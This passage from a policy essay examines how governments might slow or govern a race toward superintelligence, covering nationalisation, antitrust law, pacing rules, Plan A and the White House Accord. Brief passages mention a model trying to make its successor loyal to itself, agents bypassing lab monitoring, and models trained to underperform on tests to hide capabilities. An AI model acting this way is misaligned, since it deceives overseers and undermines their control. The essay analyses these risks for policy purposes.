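Someone who left a secret project could describe their fears only in the vaguest terms, whereas Jacob Coxon could explain his in public when he left Anthropic. The law protects whistleblowers at government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety through approved channels. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that this would be enough, because a researcher who fears that a model might escape human control can seldom say when or how. She favours a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

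Kokotajlo also sees a political obstacle to whistleblowing. If a company kept its work secret from the president, a worried employee could go to the White House, which might shut the work down. Once the president has joined the project, he is likely to see that employee as a traitor.

**Courts.** In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained few if any real secrets. An AI project could hide an embarrassing accident in the same way.

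### What Congress knew about the bomb

The Manhattan Project shows how little a legislature might learn about such a program. Officials first paid for the bomb with money that Congress had approved for other things. In 1944 they needed $800 million more, which they hid in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, the reporter who pieced the story together, says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight members of Congress knew what the money was for. An official phoned one senator an hour before a secret briefing to invite him, and told him not to tell even his staff where he was going.

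Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, recorded that officials had mentioned the Manhattan Project to a House subcommittee "in a general way", in closed sessions and off the record. Truman, then a senator, ran an inquiry into wartime waste and asked about the project's spending. The National Constitution Center's *On this day FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* says that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, persuaded Truman to drop the matter.

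According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development, secrecy let the project's managers make decisions with little regard for normal politics, which was an overwhelming advantage. Kokotajlo writes that they hid the project from Congress partly because they feared it would cut off their money. Secrecy was less effective against spies. Stalin, whose country would become the main rival of the United States, knew more about the bomb than Congress, which was supposed to supervise the project. Security officers also investigated more than 1,500 leaks, most of them careless talk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014).

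Congress is better equipped for oversight now because it has had permanent intelligence committees since the 1970s, and it could hardly overlook a project that needed hundreds of billions of dollars and enormous data centres. But members could know that the project existed without knowing that its latest model had failed a safety test. The law still lets the defence secretary limit reports on the most sensitive programmes to a few committee leaders, and Edmondson thinks senior members of such committees tend to keep secrets.

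### Does a government project have to be secret?

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that secret, centralized development of AGI would concentrate power and make people distrust AI, much as fear of nuclear weapons turned people against nuclear power. Chessen and Martell prefer the Apollo programme as a model. Apollo and the Manhattan Project were both government projects, and each cost about 0.4% of national income a year, equivalent to $100 billion today, but Apollo was civilian and mostly open.

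Apollo is also a rare example of a government slowing down for safety during a race, in this case with the Soviet Union to reach the moon. In January 1967 a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts. NASA published its investigation, Congress held public hearings, and no American flew in space again until October 1968, 20 months after the fire. However, everyone could see that something had gone wrong. A misaligned model might give no such warning, in which case outsiders would have to be able to look for the problem.

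Opening an AI project completely would give its models to China and to criminals. Kokotajlo suggests a compromise in which the developer keeps the models' weights secret but publishes what its best internal systems can do and why it believes they are safe. The developer would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access and let its own staff criticize the safety case in public without asking permission. He estimates that this would put ten to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models. China would learn something, though he thinks its spies would discover most of it anyway. A state project could adopt these rules as easily as a company could, but it would probably have more officials with the power to classify information and a stronger habit of using it.

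### Free-market objections

Adam Thierer makes the economic case against state control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He objects to small government shareholdings as well as full nationalization. He argues that a society discovers which ideas work through competition, and that officials who had to choose among firms and designs would protect the existing ones. A supporter of safe racing may not mind slower progress in capabilities, but alignment research could also suffer if the project backed only one approach.

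Thierer's argument about regulators applies especially to a single project. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that officials responsible for an industry's performance come to equate the public's interest with that of the companies they rely on. Kahn ran the board that controlled American air fares and routes in the late 1970s, and decided that the best remedy was to abolish it. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem, because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies in the 1970s. An agency that had to deliver superintelligence before China and also judge whether it was safe would be under much greater pressure.

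Thierer's strongest objection is that a government with power over an AI lab could influence what its models told hundreds of millions of people about politics. The Trump administration has used similar power, a special share in U.S. Steel, to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. Thierer also describes how the head of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over coverage he disliked. That example weakens Thierer's case a little, because the government doesn't own those broadcasters. Some kinds of regulation therefore carry the same danger, though several owners would still be harder to intimidate than one.

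### Would checks on a single project last?

A country could try to get the benefits of a merger while limiting the project's power in its founding law. Private companies could sell versions of the project's models, as in Davidson's plan for a pre-training monopoly. Forethought suggests that the law could also forbid the project to lobby politicians, buy advertisements or invest in the media. Hastings-Woodhouse's expert board could stop unsafe training runs, but she would confine it to technical safety. The board would therefore have no grounds to object to a technically safe model that fully obeyed a president who wanted to stay in office.

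Sharing control among several governments would address that problem more directly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours a coalition of democracies, because each member would fear losing power to the others and insist on checks. Few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so a plot would need several unusual people at once. If five countries had equal votes, and each leader independently had a 10% chance of wanting a dictatorship, the chance that at least three of them, a majority, wanted one would be below 1%. The votes would matter less if all the computers were in the United States, whose president could send soldiers to the data centre. Placing essential parts of the system in different countries would help, but would also give spies more places to attack.

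Hadshar and Davidson reply that the checks in all such designs would depend on policy, which is easier to reverse than competition. A company with competitors sells its best models because it would lose money if it didn't, whereas a monopoly would sell them only because a rule required it, and might ignore the rule once it was powerful enough.

Recent events support them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate the inspectors. In June 2025 he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse considers perhaps the closest existing model for her board. Companies licensed to sell the project's models might defend the rules more stubbornly, because their income would depend on those rules. But they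 would also depend on the project for every new model, so they might be afraid to complain.

Competition isn't permanent either. A government can end it by merging the labs, though it would first have to win a public fight with several rich companies. The market could also end it, because only one lab might survive if training costs grew faster than revenue. Forethought argues that there is room for at least two projects as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, since each could then cover its costs with half the revenue.

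An intelligence explosion could end competition faster than either. In *AI 2027*, AI eventually speeds up research 200-fold. At that rate, one month's work equals almost 17 years at the ordinary pace, so a lab only one month behind might be unable to restrain the leader. Forethought proposes rules to keep the others close enough to do so. The leader might have to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. These rules are also policy, which a government could repeal. But as long as they held, several companies would have both the means and the motive to defend them, unlike any board or inspector inside a single project.

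If Lab B is one month behind Lab A, Lab A can't use its AI to dominate the country, but it also can't pause for six months without losing its lead. Merging the labs would allow the pause by removing Lab B as a competitor, but Lab B might have been the only organization able to tell the public that Lab A's model was dangerous. A rule that made both labs pause would leave Lab B a separate company, with its own engineers and its own reasons to watch Lab A during the pause.

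## Can rival companies be restrained without merging them?

A country can use its national lead to improve safety without merging its labs if every lab near the frontier slows down at about the same time. Each lab also needs a way to know that the others have slowed down, because a lab that sped up in secret could win the race. Laws, agreements between companies, promises and shared ownership might achieve this, but only if they bind the lab that least wants to slow down.

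### What should a licence cover?

A licensing law could require companies to get a regulator's approval before training a powerful model, or only before releasing it. A lab that needs permission only to release a model can finish it, keep it inside the company and use it to build the next one. Labs A and B would both have to wait before selling their models, but could keep racing towards superintelligence in the meantime. Amodei's proposal that the government should be able to block dangerous releases has this gap.

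OpenAI's proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, is weaker. It argues that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must decide the rules for powerful AI. But the Institute for Security and Technology's critique, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), points out that the government's evaluator could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead anyway after a deadline.

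A law can cover work inside a lab if it regulates the company as a whole instead of each model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that such a law might apply to any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or computing power passed a certain level. Regulators could then examine, for example, how the company guards its research secrets or whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. A speed limit would fit this kind of law because a lab's speed depends on how it uses all its computers and staff.

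Regulators would also need a standard for approval, and one candidate is the safety case, which British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already need. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that labs start writing and sharing them, and that governments consider using them to check whether companies obey future rules. Like Hastings-Woodhouse's rules for a single project, a law requiring a convincing safety case would amount to a pause until somebody could write one.

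### Four ways to limit the speed of research

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out rules the United States could impose on its own labs. The group spent less than a week on the proposals and calls them tentative, but they are unusually specific.

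| Rule | What every lab would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Use all its computing power to serve customers | Staff can still make models more efficient, and labs may stockpile training data for later |
| Fixed shares | Use at least 70% of its computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | It slows labs most while their models are still fairly weak |
| Older models only | Use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
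| Risk cap | Keep its estimated risk of catastrophe below a monthly limit | It depends on the judgement of the people who estimate the risk |

Any of these rules would leave the labs as separate companies and apply to all of them at once, so Lab A would not lose its place by obeying. The AI Futures Project would start with the pause, which needs the least preparation. It would then move to fixed shares or older models, and finally to the risk cap.

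Auditors often can't tell safety research from capability research, so a lab could pass off one as the other. The group would require labs to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A lab that used its safety share to build stronger models would then be funding work that benefited its competitors. But labs may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to protect them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked.

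Fixed shares would leave 5% of computing power for capability research. The group assumes that findings from safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% would, for an effective total of 10%. By Gan's formula, a 10% limit would stretch the takeoff from 18 months to about 28, so the country would need about ten months to spare. The limit would also lower the chance of catastrophe to 52%, not counting any benefit from the additional safety research.

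In the latest public indexes, the American lead is two to four months. The AI Futures Project estimates four to eight, but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the American labs halted. Chinese labs learn much from American models and methods, so they would slow down too if they had nothing new to copy. If this is right, the example of Labs A and B, in which the foreign rival keeps moving at full speed, understates how long a country can pause. The one-year estimate is a judgement, and nobody can test it unless the American labs stop.

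### A cap on risk

Under the risk cap, several outside assessors would work inside each lab with the same access as its employees. Each assessor would estimate the chance that the lab's work over a set period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates and require every lab to stay below a limit. Gan took his 75% risk for three racing labs from the group's example. In that example, the cap could reduce the risk to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group translates this into roughly 1% a month for each lab.

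That translation depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Three labs that each run a 1% risk every month reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months. If the cap slowed them enough to stretch the takeoff to 30 months, the combined risk would be about 60%. A monthly limit therefore needs a limit on total risk too. Even 40% is an enormous risk to allow by law. The group notes that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only about once in a billion flight hours.

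The cap's main advantage is that it can slow labs down when the danger is greatest. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the increase in capability, which takes only the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. Assessors could let labs move fairly fast until then and slow them down for those three months.

A cap would also encourage labs to take precautions besides slowing down. If a lab caught its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself, a speed limit would let the lab continue slowly. Under a cap, the lab would probably have to stop using that model until it had fixed the problem. The labs might even agree to use safer methods that were ten times less efficient, because this would lower every lab's score.

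### Plan A

The AI Futures Project developed these domestic rules from a larger plan. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the agreement would work. The two governments trace about 98.5% of the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Existing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, keep training models there. A ceiling limits the models' capabilities, and the two countries raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, then use it to work on alignment for years before anyone builds superintelligence.

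The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would let companies keep their own data centres but make nearly all their research public. Anyone could read the code and see the results of experiments. The models' weights would stay inside the data centres, and outgoing data would be limited to about one megabyte a second, so copying the weights out would be very slow.

In Gan's model, publishing every finding removes the contest between labs, and the transparency plan gives an example of how this might happen. Many current models reason in readable text, which people can check for signs of bad intentions. Researchers might make models more capable by letting them reason in a form that no human can read. Each company has a reason to work on this in case a competitor does it first. If all research were public, a company could safely leave the idea alone, because it would see at once if anyone else took it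 up.

Plan A keeps several companies, and wide access to comparable AI is one of its four principles, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. But instead of using the national lead, the United States gives up most of it in return for Chinese agreement to the same limits. The group behind the plan guesses that about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak under full publication, compared with 14% if researchers had to stay inside secure sites. Without a deal, full publication would give China that progress with nothing in return, so the group's domestic rules require labs to publish only their safety research.

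Critics doubt that governments could run such a system. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a researcher at the evaluator METR thinks full publication would be hard to achieve and outside audits are more likely. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to ban. In the scenario, American risk assessors are frightened by a new way for models to keep learning after release, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. A domestic regulator would face similar questions whenever a lab invented something the rules didn't mention, though it could settle them without a foreign government's consent.

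### What does antitrust law allow?

American law makes it risky for the labs to agree not to build superintelligence, as David Sacks suggested they could. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as automatically illegal. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

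Safety is a poor defence for an agreement between competitors. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The court ruled against the society, because competitors can't excuse an agreement by saying that competition itself is harmful. A lab that defended a joint pause by saying that racing was dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

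The government has also sued companies for slowing research together. In 1969 it accused the big American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay pollution-control equipment for cars. The companies had presented their arrangement as research cooperation, and they agreed to end it in a settlement. They were accused of holding back something that protected the public, whereas the labs would be holding back something dangerous. That difference would help the labs only if a court accepted it.

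Congress has made some room for cooperation. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their venture in time but later lose a case pay only for the harm they caused, instead of three times as much. Labs could use the act to share the cost of alignment research, or to develop tests and build tools for monitoring models together.

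The act would not protect an agreement to slow down. It does not cover agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, unless the restriction is needed to protect the venture's secrets. It also gives some protection to organizations that write technical standards, but not to the companies that take part in them. A pledge by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to limit their own training runs would therefore have to be legal under ordinary antitrust law.

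Gan thinks lawmakers could treat agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but he does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. If the labs could meet to discuss how much computing power to devote to customers, they might also find it easy to discuss what to charge them.

Labs have two ways to avoid most of these problems. They can lobby together for a common rule, because the law protects joint appeals to the government, even by competitors. If Congress then orders all the labs to slow down, they are obeying a law and don't need an agreement. Or they can join a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor such agreements between competitors for national defence. Companies that join have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let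 medical suppliers coordinate during the Covid pandemic. Nobody has tried to use it to slow an industry down, and a court might doubt that a law about production covers a pause.

A new antitrust exemption would need to apply to every frontier lab and cover only agreements on safety measures and the speed of research. It should bar any discussion of prices, wages or customers, require officials to attend meetings, and expire unless Congress renews it. Inspections would be just as important, because the exemption would remove a legal obstacle to cooperation, but labs would still be tempted to cheat.

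### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

OpenAI's 2018 charter makes an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The two organizations would work out the details at the time, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI's charter still contained the promise to help a rival project in 2025, but OpenAI has not publicly applied it to any competitor and still competes with Anthropic to release the leading model. That doesn't clearly break the promise, because OpenAI decides for itself whether a project is safety-conscious and close enough to AGI. The project must also be ahead, so neither lab has to help the other when the two are level, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest.

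OpenAI in effect promised a partial merger. Even if it kept the promise, only one competitor would leave the race. Gan's results for two labs instead of three suggest that this would still be a large gain for a voluntary act. But the remaining labs would have no duty to slow down, and antitrust officials might object if one of the two leading labs stopped competing to help the other.

### Could shared ownership make labs less competitive?

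In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, proposes that people and governments worldwide should own the companies that build AGI. He suggests that even a rival power such as China could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% of a company. Companies could reserve shares with many more votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. He hopes rival countries would be less eager to race if they had a stake in the winner.

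The host government would promise not to nationalize the companies, but it would still regulate them. It could stop a company from developing more advanced models until the company met safety standards. This power comes from ordinary law, so a country could have it without changing who owns the companies.

Bostrom describes versions with one company and with several, and does not say which is better. He recognizes that competition weakens restraint, because if one company refuses to develop a harmful product, another may sell it instead. In the one-company version, that company could merge with its competitors by buying them through the stock market, and the government could agree not to enforce antitrust law against it.

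Private investors could have the same interest in restraint as Sanders's fund, but only if they held equal stakes in all the labs. Ordinary investors around the world would probably own different amounts of each company, and many would have little influence over the founders. Large shareholders who told several labs to slow down together could face antitrust claims themselves.

### The White House Accord

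On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not specifically about AI that surpasses humans. Each company promised four layers of protection:

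1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring, which warned that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns. The White House's encouragement doesn't necessarily protect the companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not escape a price-fixing charge by showing that officials had tacitly approved their conduct.

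The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. The signatories accepted that turning the steps into law might make sense later, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering it.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to deadlines on 3 December after meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The December list of companies includes SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

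| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form a team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

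A company could meet every deadline without slowing down. It has to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. The companies also set their own minimum standards, so one lab's minimum may be much lower than another's.

Gan argues that the accord would not slow the race even if everyone complied, because each lab would still gain as much from arriving early. Making the four layers compulsory would not help either, he argues, because a lab could have excellent controls and still choose its own speed. He also expects labs to respond to better safety by going faster. In his model, if audits made safety research 25% more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by increasing capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the risk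 falls only to 66%.

That is still a fall of nine percentage points. Audits could also help in ways that Gan's model leaves out, such as by revealing that a lab had ignored a failed test or that its agents had bypassed its monitoring. But other labs and the public might not find out, because the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

The auditors could become more valuable if Congress later passed a common rule, because nobody can enforce a limit on capability research without seeing how each lab uses its computers. The AI Futures Project recommends choosing auditors and agreeing on their access in advance. Trusted assessments might also help labs hold back without a law. Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms can sustain a slower pace if each quickly learns when the other speeds up, and auditors could supply that information. For now, each company hires its own auditor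 and decides how much to show them, so it is unclear whether the accord will produce auditors who can do this.

### Would companies capture or evade the rules?

A company that pays its own auditor may get a generous verdict. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to assess their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government appoint several assessors and give each assessor's estimate the same weight at every lab, so that no company could choose the most lenient. It still expects labs to put heavy pressure on the assessors, and admits that an institution able to resist that pressure is difficult to build.

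The government could abuse the rules too. An official who disliked Anthropic could pressure assessors to raise its risk score but not its competitors' scores, and nobody could easily prove that the score was unfair. Rules about computing power are harder to abuse in this way because they depend on facts, such as whether a lab used 70% of its computers for customers. A country that does not trust its government might therefore prefer fixed shares of computing power, even though a well-run risk cap would do more for safety.

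Labs could evade fixed shares in several ways. A lab could sell computing time to an outside company, have that company generate training data, and then buy the data. It could also train new models on records of its customers' conversations, or train a model to do badly on tests so that regulators underestimated its progress. The AI Futures Project would ban such purchases and any training on customer data. Auditors would work inside the labs, and the government would protect and interview whistleblowers. Auditors could also briefly train a model on the skills being tested, which should reveal hidden abilities.

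These checks don't have to be perfect, because a frontier training run needs a huge number of chips for weeks or months and involves many employees, any of whom could report it. Small improvements are harder to police, because a few researchers can find a better algorithm without using much computing power. A domestic limit would therefore slow labs down more reliably than it would stop them.

The companies might prevent the rules from passing. Plan A, quoted by hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, predicts that the leading labs will put up strong opposition and will come to believe in whatever strategy lets them keep gaining power. Some of the labs' leaders have asked for common rules, so the opposition may not be united. But a leader can support a common rule in principle and still oppose every specific version that would cost the company money.

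### Would the rules come too late?

Congress can take years to pass a law, and an AI takeoff might last 18 months. Members of the AI Futures Project are confident that strong limits should begin when AI can fully automate software engineering, but they disagree about whether such limits would be worthwhile today. Their median estimates for when AI will reach that point fall between 2027 and 2030.

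The group believes the government could order a pause now with almost no preparation, though some of the other rules might need an act of Congress. A pause is simple enough to check, because the lab has to use all its computers for customers. It would also give officials time to set up something better. The group suggests trying a small version first, such as requiring labs to use 5% to 20% of their computing power for published safety research.

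*Radical Optionality* recommends something similar for governments that are unwilling to restrict AI yet. They could require companies to report on their models, protect whistleblowers and train officials, without creating significant barriers to innovation. These measures would shorten the time between a decision to act and an effective rule, though they wouldn't slow the labs down themselves. A merger would need even more preparation than a rule.

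### Would fear of China prevent a domestic limit?

President Trump wants to keep the American lead over China, and a rule that slowed only American labs would shrink it. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could lift the limit if Chinese labs came too close. China might also choose to slow down for its own safety. American officials would also have working rules to offer if the two countries later negotiated.

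The group also argues that a slowdown could reduce theft. American labs can't yet keep out the best Chinese spies, so if a lab races to a much stronger model, China may soon steal it. If the labs used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States might have a larger lead when AI was most dangerous, provided security improved before the lead ran out. The argument should appeal even to officials who care more about beating China than about alignment.

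Congress could make the limit depend on how far China is behind. For instance, the limit might apply while the best Chinese model was at least four months behind, and loosen automatically if the gap narrowed. Every American lab would get the same permission on the same day, so none would have to guess when the others would speed up. But the gap is hard to measure. Estimates in 2026 ranged from about two months to ten, so the same rule could have required a slowdown or forbidden nothing, depending on the measure used. Labs that wanted to speed up would have reason to favour the measure that showed the smallest gap.
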